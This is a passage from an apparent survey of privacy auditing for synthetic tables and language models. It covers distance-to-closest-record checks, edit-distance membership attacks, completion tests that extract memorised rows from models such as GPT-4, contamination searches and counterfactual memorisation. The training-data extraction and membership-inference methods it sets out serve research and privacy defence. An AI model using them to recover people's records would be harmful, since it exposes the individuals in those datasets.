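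In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed all three tests. BayNet on the census did worst, with 12% of tables failing at least one test. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the targets, and for some targets it exceeded 0.8. With 1,000 test tables, the standard error is about 0.02, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance. For BayNet on the census, the attack worked equally well on the tables that passed, so passing the tests did not mean a table was safer.

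Unusual records are easier to attack, but they were not the only ones that leaked. For BayNet on Adult Income, all 1,000 training records were attacked. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every synthetic table passed the DCR test. Using any other percentile up to the 10th in that test, instead of the usual 5th, made no difference.

The average DCR was no more informative. For TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, two diffusion models for tables, an attack that used only the synthetic data identified more than 5% of the training records in most tables without mistaking any held-out record for a training record. The strongest correlation between this success rate and the average DCR was +0.47, so larger distances went with more leakage. With only ten tables per model, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support using the average as a privacy score.

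These attacks assume that the attacker knows the target's whole record, has plenty of similar data and can train the same kind of generator hundreds of times. The AUC is therefore a better measure of how much information the synthetic table contains about a person than of a likely attacker's success rate.

### Copied strings of digits

Language models write numbers as text, so they can copy most of a number's digits and still get its size badly wrong. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such copies using *edit distance* (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Turning 17.5 into 17.6 takes one substitution.

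Suppose that a real row has the survey weight 187204 and a bank balance of 52936. Two generated rows compare with it as follows:

| Generated row | Straight-line distance | Columns that differ | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 987204, 2936 | about 801,600 | 2 | 2 |
| 187311, 52841 | about 143 | 2 | 6 |

The first row is numerically far from the real row, but it repeats nine of the real row's 11 digits in order. The only differences are one substitution (1 to 9) and one deletion (the 5). The second row has similar amounts but few of the same digits. It is closer to the real row by straight-line distance, so it looks like the copy, and Hamming distance cannot distinguish the two.

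Ward and colleagues write each row as a string and find its edit distance to the nearest generated row. The smaller the distance, the more likely the row was in the training data. They measure how well this distance separates training rows from held-out ones. The attack needs only the synthetic table, with no shadow models.

In one experiment, three models were given 32, 64 or 128 rows of a table in the prompt and asked for the same number of new rows. With 35 public tables, three prompt sizes and three repetitions, this made 315 runs per model. One of the models, TabPFN-V2, is a transformer built for tables, and the other two are general language models.

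| Model | Mean AUC, all runs | Mean AUC, 20 highest runs | Example rows identified with no false alarms, 20 highest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-V2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

With so few rows in each run, the top 20 of 315 runs would average roughly 0.6 even if a model copied nothing, so GPT-4o-mini's average of 0.60 is not alarming. An average of 0.97 is far beyond chance. In one TabPFN-V2 run with 128 rows of baseball statistics, the edit-distance score separated the two groups perfectly, while attacks based on whole-row distance did not detect the leak.

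The other experiment trained generators on five tables:

| Generator | AUC, lowest to highest table |
|---|---|
| RealTabFormer (based on GPT-2) | 0.59–0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.51–0.64 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.50–0.59 |
| GReaT (based on GPT-2) | 0.50–0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50–0.58 |
| TVAE | 0.48–0.51 |
| CTGAN | 0.48–0.50 |

RealTabFormer leaked the most, although its training includes a safeguard based on the DCR. The attack performed near chance on TVAE and CTGAN, which are not language models and do not write numbers digit by digit. But CTGAN is the generator that exposed the person from the Netherlands. An AUC near 0.5 is evidence against the kind of leak that the attack detects, but because it is an average over many rows, it can miss one very exposed person.

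Ward and colleagues suggest that some of these generators behave less like models of a distribution and more like the near-copier, which slightly alters training rows. The runs with near-perfect separation support this. Their other evidence is weaker. RealTabFormer's AUC rose by up to 20 percentage points when the synthetic table grew from the original table's size to ten times that size. It also rose with the number of digits per row, up to about 100 digits. But both increases could occur without the model storing more, because more output gives an attacker more evidence about any leaky model, and longer strings make accidental matches rarer.

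They also conclude that leakage grows with model size, but the comparison doesn't establish this. TabPFN-V2, a small model, leaked more than GPT-4o-mini, and among the fine-tuned models, Mistral 7B leaked less than several smaller ones.

Edit distance can also miss copied numbers when their format changes. If a model copies 17.5 as 17.500, the distance is 2 although the value is identical. Numbers should therefore be put in a common format before the distance is computed.

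### Copying from the prompt or recalling the training data

The models in the prompting experiment had the example rows in their prompts, so they could copy the digits without having stored anything during training. Those results are therefore not evidence of memorisation in the sense used here. The fine-tuned models had no rows in the prompt, so their leaks must come from training.

Some of the 35 tables, including California Housing, were on the web long before these models existed, and the models may have stored parts of them. This is unlikely to explain the high AUCs, because the held-out rows came from the same public files. A model that recalled a file from its training should generate records about equally close to the example rows and the held-out rows, so the AUC mainly measures what the example rows added. The distinction matters little to a hospital that puts patient records in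 a prompt, since the patients' data leak either way.

Membership attacks can also miss leakage when the generated records are copies. Given only the column names of Adult Income, Gemini 3.6 Flash mostly copied the file's first 25 rows. Nnona ran four membership attacks on this output, using 3,000 candidate rows, half from the training split and half held out. The best attack had an advantage (twice the AUC, minus 1) of 0.012, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacks missed the copying because Nnona had split the file after Gemini was trained, so the model could have memorised rows from both halves. Few of the 25 copied rows would also have been among the 3,000 candidates.

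Whether the copies appear also depends on the prompt. When Nnona gave the same model a list of how many records should have each value, none of the 25 rows appeared in its output. The model could still recite almost all of them in a separate test, so checking only the synthetic table would have missed what it had stored.

### The case for distance as a cheap screen

The best argument for the DCR is that it is fast and needs little data. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) ran a DCR check in less than 0.2 seconds, using only the synthetic table and some held-out records. Their shadow-model attack had to train the generator 1,200 times to assess a single person's record, and it needed extra data at least 19 times the size of the training table. That many training runs would usually be infeasible for a large language model.

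The DCR also detects the crudest kind of leak, bulk copying of training records. When Scassola and colleagues replaced a growing share of a synthetic table with real training records, the DCR score rose in step with the best result any membership attack could achieve. The DCR takes very little compute, so it is worth running before more demanding checks.

Researchers can mistake a passed distance test for proof of safety. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* used DCR histograms to check data that a language model had written after seeing as few as 30 real rows, and concluded that individual records had not leaked. The histograms had no peak at zero, which is good evidence against exact copies but not enough to rule out other leaks. The distance measure compared numbers by size, so it could not detect copied digit strings, and the paper had no held-out baseline. Prompts with few example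 rows may also be the riskiest. In the experiments by Ward and colleagues, the mean AUC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.67 with 32 example rows and 0.60 with 128.

Nnona uses the DCR more cautiously. Rows generated by a version of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned with privacy protection had a median distance of 0.105 to the training data, compared with 0.145 for real held-out rows. The generated rows were closer because they were typical, although the smaller distance looks like copying. When Nnona compared their distances to equally large sets of training and held-out rows, they were about as likely to be closer to one set as to the other. Nnona also ran membership attacks and recall tests.

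*The DCR Delusion* argues for replacing distance measures entirely with membership inference. That seems too strong when the alternative is no check at all, but the evidence suggests that the DCR has poor sensitivity. Scassola and colleagues tested 33 combinations of table and generator, and the DCR consistently indicated a risk in only three. Results also depend on the version of the test. Their DCR score for BayNet on Adult Income was 0.76, a clear warning, but BayNet's tables for the same dataset always passed the tests in *The DCR Delusion*. A failed DCR check is a good reason to investigate, but a pass rules out little beyond bulk copying.

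### Alternatives proposed in 2026

ReMIA, the method that Scassola and colleagues propose, needs only two training runs of the generator. It trains the same generator on two tables that differ in some or all of their records, and each run produces a synthetic table. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two synthetic tables and tests it on the real records that were in only one of the training tables. If the classifier predicts which table each record came from better than chance, the synthetic tables contain information about those records. The method needs at most as much extra data as the training table contains.

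This avoids the main weakness of the DCR because the classifier can give informative columns more weight than uninformative ones. ReMIA's score was above 0.5 in all four repetitions for 24 of the 33 combinations. A generator that leaked nothing would score above 0.5 in all four about one time in 16, so chance can't explain the result.

The shadow-model attack was still more sensitive for the most unusual record in each table, detecting a risk in 19 of the 21 combinations where it was practical to run. Its scores had almost no correlation with ReMIA's (0.17), probably because ReMIA averages over many records and one exposed person barely changes the average. All three researchers work at Aindo, which makes synthetic data, and none of the public generators they tested was a language model.

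Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, keep the nearest distance but turn it into a probability. They measure how far each real record is from its closest synthetic record, then fit one smooth curve to the distances of training records and another to those of held-out records. If f and g are the heights of these curves at distance d, and the two groups are equally large, then

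P(in the training data | d) = f(d) / (f(d) + g(d))

An auditor can use these probabilities to estimate how many people an attacker could identify with very few false positives, which can't be worked out from a single average distance. The method was about 200,000 times faster than shadow-model attacks. Its accuracy ranged from around 50% for four of six generators on UK census data to 97.5% for a Bayesian network on Texas hospital records.

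Pathak and colleagues interpret the distance better, but they still reduce each record to one whole-row distance, which loses information. The person from the Netherlands would get an unremarkable probability, because no synthetic record was especially close to hers.

A different approach is to limit leaks in advance. Nnona gives the language model noisy counts in place of real records, using *differential privacy*. This guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. For any membership test, it follows that

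true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The limit holds even for rare values, digit strings and combinations nobody has thought to check. At Nnona's setting of ε = 2, it is 0.762, which would still permit a serious leak, although the strongest attack on the Adult Income tables generated this way reached only 0.035. The guarantee covers what the noisy counts reveal about the private table, but not records the language model had already stored from public data.

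## Which tests show that particular rows were stored?

The most direct evidence that a model has stored a row is that it can complete the row exactly, including values nobody could predict. Bordt and colleagues built four tests on this idea. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could complete random rows of Titanic, OpenML Diabetes, Wine and Iris, but only the opening rows of Adult Income and California Housing. Passing is strong evidence of memorisation, but failing is much weaker evidence against it, because a model may have stored rows that the prompt doesn't bring out.

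### The four completion tests

Unlike free sampling, these tests put part of the real data in the prompt. Most popular tables circulate as a standard text file with one row per line, and a model trained on such a file may be able to continue it as it would any other text. All four tests run at temperature 0, so the model gives its most likely continuation.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | What the test assumes |
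|---|---|---|---|
| Header | The start of the file, cut off within an early row | At least the next row, exactly | A standard file exists |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The next row, exactly | A standard file with a fixed row order |
| Feature completion | All values of a random row except one | The missing value, exactly | A column whose values are nearly unique |
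| First token | The same rows as in row completion | The next row's first token, more often than a predictor without memory | Random row order, or a good baseline for a predictable one |

In one header test on Adult Income, the prompt stopped in the middle of the third person's occupation, after "Handlers-cleane". The model finished the word and the row, then continued with the next people in the file and their correct survey weights. A model that had only learned the distribution could have finished the word, but it couldn't have predicted who came next or their weights. The experimenters cut the file at four places and counted the best completion, but the extra attempts hardly improve the chance of guessing a survey weight.

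The row completion test uses the same reasoning for the rest of the file. Neighbouring rows can help a good predictor guess the next row if the file is sorted, but they seldom determine every value in it.

Feature completion doesn't depend on row order. For OpenML Diabetes, the missing value is the family-history score. Its third decimal place is hard to predict from the other measurements, so a model that had learned only the distribution would rarely give the right value.

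The first-token test is less demanding, so it needs a baseline. The rows of Adult Income are in random order, so the best strategy without memory is to guess the most common first token every time, which is right about 26% of the time. For files with a predictable order, Bordt and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the token from the preceding rows. This baseline reached 95% on Wine and California Housing, so the test can hardly detect memorisation there, because a model that had memorised the rows could score only slightly higher.

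All four tests also need data with enough entropy. In one run on the credit dataset FICO, GPT-4 completed one of 25 rows, but that row was just −9 repeated, and the dataset contains many copies of it. Bordt and colleagues therefore judged most results by hand. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the tests without an exact error rate.

### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The percentages below give GPT-3.5 first and GPT-4 second. They come from 250 attempts per test, or somewhat fewer for the small Wine and Iris tables.

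| Dataset | Header | Next row | Nearly unique value | First token (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle Titanic | Pass | 78%, 89% | 95%, 94% | Not run |
| OpenML Diabetes | Pass | 7%, 32% | 95%, 97% | 17%, 38% (25%) |
| Wine | Pass | 10%, 51% | 43%, 74% | Not run |
| Iris | Pass | 26%, 92% | No such column | 65%, 96% (50%) |
| Adult Income | Pass | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 24%, 27% (26%) |
| California Housing | Pass | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.4% | Not run |
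| FICO | Fail | 0.4%, 0.8% | 0.8%, 5.6% | 48%, 31% (47%) |
| Spaceship Titanic | Fail | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.8% | Not run |

The results for the first four datasets leave little doubt that the models stored particular rows. For Titanic, the missing value was the passenger's full name, and both models supplied it for about 19 in 20 passengers. No model could recover hundreds of names by prediction alone. GPT-4 could also write out the whole Iris file from its first few lines, though this alone would be weaker evidence because the rows in Iris resemble each other.

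The Diabetes results show why one test isn't enough. GPT-3.5 gave the correct family-history score for 95% of patients, yet it completed the next row only 7% of the time and did worse than the baseline on the first-token test. Feature completion tests recall of which values belong to the same patient, while row completion also tests recall of which patient comes next in the file. GPT-3.5 had probably stored most of the records but not their order, and the first-token test alone would have given no evidence of this.

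On Adult Income and California Housing, the models passed the header test but recalled almost nothing from random places in the file. Passing the header test therefore doesn't show that a model has stored a whole table.

Neither model passed any test on the restricted FICO data or the newer Spaceship Titanic. They also failed on two tables built from the 2022 American Community Survey, a small table of intensive-care patients, and the unpublished Pneumonia records. GPT-4 probably got its 5.6% on FICO by guessing, because the missing value is a number of months that many borrowers share.

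### How much can a failed test miss?

A highly *significant* test rarely gives a positive result when there is nothing to find, and a test's *power* is its chance of detecting something that is there. Bordt and colleagues describe their tests as highly significant but say that little is known about the tests' power.

Part of the uncertainty comes from sample size. If a model can complete a share r of a table's rows, the probability of no successes in 250 attempts is (1 − r)²⁵⁰. This stays above 5% until r reaches about 1.2%, so GPT-4 could have scored zero even if it was able to complete about 390 of the 32,561 rows of Adult Income. The first-token test is less sensitive. With 250 attempts, the standard error around a 26% baseline is 2.8 percentage points, so a model would have to have memorised the first tokens of about 7.5% of the rows to exceed the baseline by two standard errors.

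The model may also need a different prompt, and more attempts would not solve that problem. The row copier has stored all the records but not their order. If it responded to each prompt with a random row of Adult Income, it would give the correct next row only about once in 32,561 attempts. The near-copier would fail every time because it always changes one value.

GPT-3.5 reproduced real survey weights in its free samples but couldn't match them to people, so the feature completion test missed what the model had memorised.

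Looking at near misses would make row completion more sensitive. For files in random order, Bordt and colleagues suggest testing whether the model's completions are more similar to the true next row than to random rows of the same file. If the model has not memorised the file, its completions should be equally similar to both. This comparison could detect a row that the model had stored with a few mistakes, and the test would have a known error rate.

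### Open-weight and newer models

Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five models whose weights are public. Four of them, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, reproduced the opening rows of most popular tables. All five, including the much smaller OLMo 7B, completed random rows of Iris. Only Gemma 2 clearly did so for Titanic, and none did for Diabetes or Wine. Judging by these tests, these models stored whole tables less often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

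Silvestri and colleagues reran all four tests on other open models and got results near zero except on Iris, but some of the zeros look wrong. Qwen 32B completed 182 of 250 Iris rows correctly but scored 0 of 250 on first tokens, even though a correct row must begin with the correct token. On Adult Income, every model scored zero on first tokens, although always guessing the most common token would be right about a quarter of the time. The scoring may have failed to recognise the models' answers, so these zeros are poor evidence that the models had stored nothing.

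They argue that exact recall is too strict a test and propose multiple-choice questions. In one kind, the model sees a row with 20% of its columns hidden and picks the missing values from five options. In the other, it picks the real row from five similar ones. At least four of the six models in their summary did significantly better than random guessing on each of Adult Income, Titanic, Iris and a table of credit-card defaults. None of the six did on the other four public tables or on an invented one.

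These questions are easier to pass, but passing them is weaker evidence that a row was stored, because a model can often choose the most plausible option without having seen the row. On the Titanic dataset, the models still did fairly well on an altered version in which each column had been refilled independently, so part of their success came from knowing which values are common. They also beat baselines that used only these frequencies, but a model could do that by learning how the columns are related, without storing any rows.

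Ronval and colleagues ran a yes-or-no version on nine datasets. In half of the real rows, they replaced one value with a value from another row, then asked each model whether each row was original. Most open models were right about half the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right 59–60% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 was right 70% of the time. Each model was tested on 900 rows, so chance alone can't explain the higher scores. But learned relationships could explain them, because a swap sometimes creates an implausible person, such as a 17-year-old widow. Swapping only survey weights would be a better test of memory, since a wrong weight looks as plausible as the right one.

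Nnona ran the original tests most recently, on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the results on Adult Income resemble GPT-4's from 2023. The model recited the opening rows but completed none of 25 random rows and none of 25 survey weights. It got 8 of 25 first tokens right, while always choosing the most common token would have got 7. It filled in categorical columns no better than a classifier trained on the other columns, so those answers don't indicate stored rows either. With only 25 attempts, however, a model able to complete 11% of the file, or about 3,700 rows, would still have a 5% chance of completing none.

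*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) removes every row of one class from the prompt, then has the model classify the removed rows. A model that relied only on the prompt would score about zero against the original labels, because the prompt would contain no examples of the missing class. The model tested recovered the labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast-cancer table, and to a large extent for Wine and a bank's marketing table. This is good evidence that the model was already familiar with the datasets, but not necessarily that it had stored their rows, since knowing the three Iris species and their usual sizes could also be enough to name the missing one.

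### Does recognising the data improve predictions?

A model that has stored a dataset may recall an answer it is supposed to predict. Bordt and colleagues tested for this by changing the data slightly. They gave each model 20 labelled rows and had it predict the label of another row, for example whether a Titanic passenger survived. They then repeated the task with small digit changes that hardly affect ordinary classifiers, and with names and other unique identifiers replaced, to make the rows harder to recognise.

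The table gives accuracy on the original data, then on the altered data.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% → 82% | 81% → 79% | 81% → 80% |
| Adult Income | 81% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 82% → 82% |
| OpenML Diabetes | 74% → 73% | 69% → 69% | 70% → 71% |
| Wine | 96% → 95% | 92% → 91% | 93% → 92% |
| Iris | 99% → 95% | 97% → 93% | 99% → 92% |
| ACS Income (2022 survey) | 78% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 77% → 77% |
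| ACS Travel (2022 survey) | 62% → 62% | 62% → 62% | 63% → 64% |
| FICO | 67% → 67% | 69% → 68% | 64% → 64% |
| Intensive-care patients | 69% → 71% | 69% → 71% | 73% → 70% |

GPT-4's 96% on Titanic is hard to explain without memorisation. Gradient-boosted trees, a strong conventional method, reached only 80% when trained on the full training data, so the passengers' details don't seem to allow a score nearly that high. After the alterations, GPT-4 fell to about the level of the trees. The names may have mattered more than the digits, because GPT-4 had memorised nearly all of them and could have recalled a passenger's fate from the name, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

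The same changes made no clear difference on the datasets that GPT-4 had not memorised. Gemma's three-point drop on the intensive-care patients is well within sampling error, since that table has only 102 rows.

Bordt and colleagues report an average drop of 6 percentage points on the memorised datasets, but that figure also reflects changes such as renamed columns and rounded numbers. The digit and identifier changes alone lowered GPT-4's accuracy by an average of 4 points across the five older datasets, or only 1.5 points if Titanic is excluded. The evidence for inflated scores is therefore strong for Titanic but modest for the other four.

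A model can also store rows without using them to predict. GPT-4 could supply 97% of the missing family-history scores in OpenML Diabetes, but it predicted the diagnosis correctly only 74% of the time, compared with 78% for logistic regression, and the alterations barely changed its accuracy. Stable accuracy on altered data is therefore not evidence against memorisation.

Comparing predictions from different periods can reveal recall without altering the data. Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 days of values from a financial series and had them predict the next day's. On the NASDAQ stock index, GPT-4's typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, after that data ended. The 2022 error was slightly worse than the 1.20% from repeating the previous day's value. Daily changes in a stock index are close to unpredictable, so the 2020 figure almost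 certainly reflects recall.

### Searching the training data of Tabula-8B

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the rows directly. Aditya Gorla and Ratish Puduppully did this in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on about 4 million web tables. They re-evaluated the model on 165 datasets and searched its training tables for the datasets on which it scored highest. Eight of the top ten overlapped with the training tables in some form.

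The clearest case is a table on women's participation in the US labour force. All 753 of its rows, including the answers, were in the training data, though some column names differed slightly, which can defeat a simple search for duplicates. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on this table. The score is weak evidence of memorisation because the inputs include each woman's wage and hours worked, and a woman who worked 1,640 hours was evidently in the labour force. Finding the rows in the training data proves that the model saw them, but it would take something like a completion test to show that it stored them.

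Stock and cryptocurrency prices had similar problems. The task was to predict which quarter of the price range a closing price fell into. The search found individual Bitcoin records, including their closing prices, in as many as four places in the training data. The inputs also contained an adjusted closing price, which is usually almost identical to the closing price.

To estimate how much the training tables helped, Gorla and Puduppully trained Tabula-8B's base model on general instructions that contained no tables. On 119 classification datasets, this control model reached 58.6% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for Tabula-8B. For price-range tasks, they also showed the control model examples of the answer format from other datasets. Tabula-8B then beat it by 17.9 percentage points on 12 financial datasets, but the two were level on 14 others. The advantage appeared where copies of the data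 are common on the web, which is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it, because financial tables also differ from the others in other ways.

Another kind of overlap is called *task leakage*. In a dataset from the exercise company Peloton, the task is to work out the day of the week of a workout from its date. No Peloton records turned up in the training data, so a check for duplicate rows would find no problem. But a search for 30 November 2021 together with "Tuesday" found 844 matches in unrelated tables, such as one on transit delays in Toronto. Tabula-8B scored 99.4%, perhaps by recalling such pairs instead of calculating the day. That makes the dataset a poor test of reasoning about tables, but the high score doesn't show that the model memorised Peloton's records, because anyone with a calendar could give the same answers without having seen them.

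## Would the model have produced the record without being trained on it?

The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the record and repeat the test. The result often depends on the rest of the training data, because a retrained model may still reproduce a deleted passage word for word if slightly different copies remain. Retraining is very expensive, and there is still little evidence that a cheaper substitute works.

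### Comparing models trained with and without the record

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the *counterfactual memorisation* of a record x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is that model's score on the record x. E is the average over many choices of S and many training runs. If M ranges from 0 to 1, a result near 0 means that the model does about as well without training on x, and a result near 1 means that it succeeds only after training on x.

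Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its patient table. It then gives the model the first half of a record and checks whether the model reproduces the rest exactly. One record describes a routine flu vaccination, and many other patients have the same values. Another contains an eight-digit insurance number.

| Record | Completed by models trained with it | Completed by models trained without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
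|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 80% | 78% | 0.02 |
| Insurance number | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |

A recall test on the hospital's own model would give both records the same score. Models trained without the record provide the baseline that this test lacks, much as held-out records do for nearest-record distances. CTGAN's leak of the one person from the Netherlands is also a difference between training with and without her record, in this case 0.92.

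Comparing two models that differ in a single record is not enough, because training is partly random. If the score on a record typically varies by 0.05 between training runs, the difference between two single models has a standard error of 0.07. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 models for each of three collections of text: news, general web pages and Wikipedia. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and not in that of the other 300. With the same variation between runs, the standard error falls to 0.006. The same 400 models also score every document, which takes far less computation than training a new pair of models for each one.

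The models were small, with about 112 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The score M was the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly from the preceding text. A press notice in capital letters had a counterfactual memorisation of 0.65 and a report about a suspended Texas student had 0.28, while two nearly identical notices about stock options had about 0.04 each. Text in unusual formats, such as television schedules and car listings, tended to have high counterfactual memorisation, so tables written out as text may be particularly easy to memorise. The hardest documents had low values because the models predicted them poorly even after training on them.

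These values probably overstate what a large model stores from one document. Each model made 60 passes over its data, far more than large models usually make, and began to overfit after about five.

A high value doesn't always mean the model stored a copy, either. If a table contains only one penguin, a model trained without it will do worse on that record, partly because it never learned that some birds can't fly. The definition of memorisation used so far compares a model with the true distribution. Counterfactual memorisation compares it with models trained on the remaining records, and those models may have learned the distribution poorly for rare kinds of record.

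### Why repeated records get low scores

Counterfactual memorisation can be low for text that a model has clearly stored. Among the about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorisation. By contrast, measures based on what a model reproduces rise with the number of copies.

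A variant of the row copier makes the reason clear. Suppose that it looks up the beginning of a record and continues from any stored copy, so it works purely from memory. A record occurs k times in the data, and each copy has an independent 25% chance of being in a model's training subset. Models trained on the record always complete it. The others fail only if none of the remaining k − 1 copies is in their subset, so

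mem = 0.75ᵏ⁻¹

The score is 1 for a record that occurs once, 0.32 for one that occurs five times and 0.08 for one that occurs ten times, although the copier has stored all of them equally well. The score also depends on the size of the subsets. If each model trained on 90% of the data, a record that occurs twice would score only 0.1.

The first ten rows of Adult Income, which GPT-4 kept repeating, appear on many web pages, so they would probably score near zero if only one of those pages were removed. A low score is good evidence that the removed copy made little difference, but not that the model would have produced the rows without any copy.

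### Did a particular record affect a partial match?

For partial matches, a related quantity is more useful. *Counterfactual influence* measures the effect of training on x on a different text x′, which can be a generated sample:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

In the invented census table, one would compare the probability of the row with the weight 203,518 under models trained with and without the married man's record. If the probabilities are the same, the nine values that match his record did not depend on it.

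Zhang and colleagues calculated this influence for news articles held back from training. It was strongest between nearly identical texts. The influence was 0.12 between two websites' versions of the same article about the former pope, and 0.07 between two differently worded reports of one hockey game. Texts built from the same template had little influence on each other because the effect was spread across many similar documents.

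"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" also examined 24,576 articles written by Grover, a model trained to write news. The largest influences of single training articles on these were about half as large as those on real held-out articles. This is only weak evidence that single sources had little influence on Grover's articles, because Grover's training data included many articles that the 400 models were not trained on.

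### Completing text after its removal from the training data

Removing many passages at once makes retraining affordable for larger models. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
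2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages from the data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word, and the share was fairly stable across model sizes. Their failure to complete the rest may not always have been due to the deletion. Liu and colleagues had selected the passages because the first model completed them, so a second model trained on the unchanged data would probably have failed to complete some of them too.

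The deleted passages were often still in the data in a slightly different form. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Another web page had the same text without one comma and with "state" in lower case, so deleting exact matches left that version in place.

Whether the amendment was still "in the training data" depends on the definition. A common definition counts a passage as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one *n-gram*, a run of n consecutive tokens, with any document there. The two versions of the amendment share a run of 18 words, so the passage is a member if n is 10 but not if n is 50. Developers' cut-offs vary; according to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI checked GPT-4's test questions for shared runs of 50 characters, while Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3.

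They therefore repeated the experiment with stricter deletion, removing any 50-token stretch that shared an n-gram with a listed passage. With n = 5, the new models completed only about 1% of the passages. Most of the completed passages were easy to continue, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a list of US states.

But this filter also removed about 31% of the training text, compared with 0.05% for exact deletion. Runs of five tokens are so common that many of the deleted stretches had probably contributed nothing to the listed passages. At n = 10, the filter removed only 1.6% of the text, but the new models could still complete some templates, such as pages that repeat a presentation's title, so no single n separates stored passages from predictable ones.

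Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text similar to six of the passages that the new models could still complete, and found near-copies of all six. Six is a small sample, but the other printed examples also look like well-known quotations, templates or simple patterns. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025), the slides for a talk on the work, Liu still treats completion as strong evidence of membership. This seems right for unpredictable text, if "membership" includes near-copies. If a model completes a patient's insurance number, the number was almost certainly in its training data, though perhaps not in the record that the hospital deleted.

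Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen and trained the models further on as many as 2,000 garbled versions of each. No single version contained the whole original passage, though all of it appeared across the set. With about half the tokens replaced at random, even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete the original exactly.

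### How altered copies add up

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much altered copies of a passage contribute to a model's memory of the original. They invented 100 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted each passage into its own book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one pass.

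They tested for memorisation by running membership inference on the originals and on 100 other invented passages that they hadn't inserted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the books contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 |
| One exact copy and nine with 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
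| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One exact copy only | 0.59 |

Changing four tokens hardly reduced the effect of the copies. Even with 32 tokens replaced, nearly a third of the passage, the nine altered copies seem to have raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.68. With 100 passages in each group, both figures have standard errors of about 0.04, so the comparison alone is not conclusive.

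Later experiments by the same researchers support this. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), they tested four other models, with five runs for each result. An altered copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, depending on the model. With 50 replaced, it still had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore had a larger effect than one exact copy.

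Shared tokens mattered more than shared meaning. Paraphrases by three language models counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that reused more of the original wording counted for more. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random counted for 0.43, even though the replacements often made no sense. Imperial College's summary of the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), therefore overstates how close reworded text comes to exact copies.

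This may change with models larger than those in the mosaic experiments, which had at most a few billion parameters. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

Token order also affects memorisation, and some methods shuffle the columns of each table record during training. When Shilov and colleagues cut passages into blocks of ten tokens and shuffled them until half of all token pairs were in the wrong order, a shuffled copy still contributed 0.44 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Much of that effect came from the blocks themselves, since blocks scattered separately through the data contributed 0.31 times as much. Shuffling columns may therefore weaken memorisation of whole records but is unlikely to prevent it,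 and it leaves a long number within one column intact.

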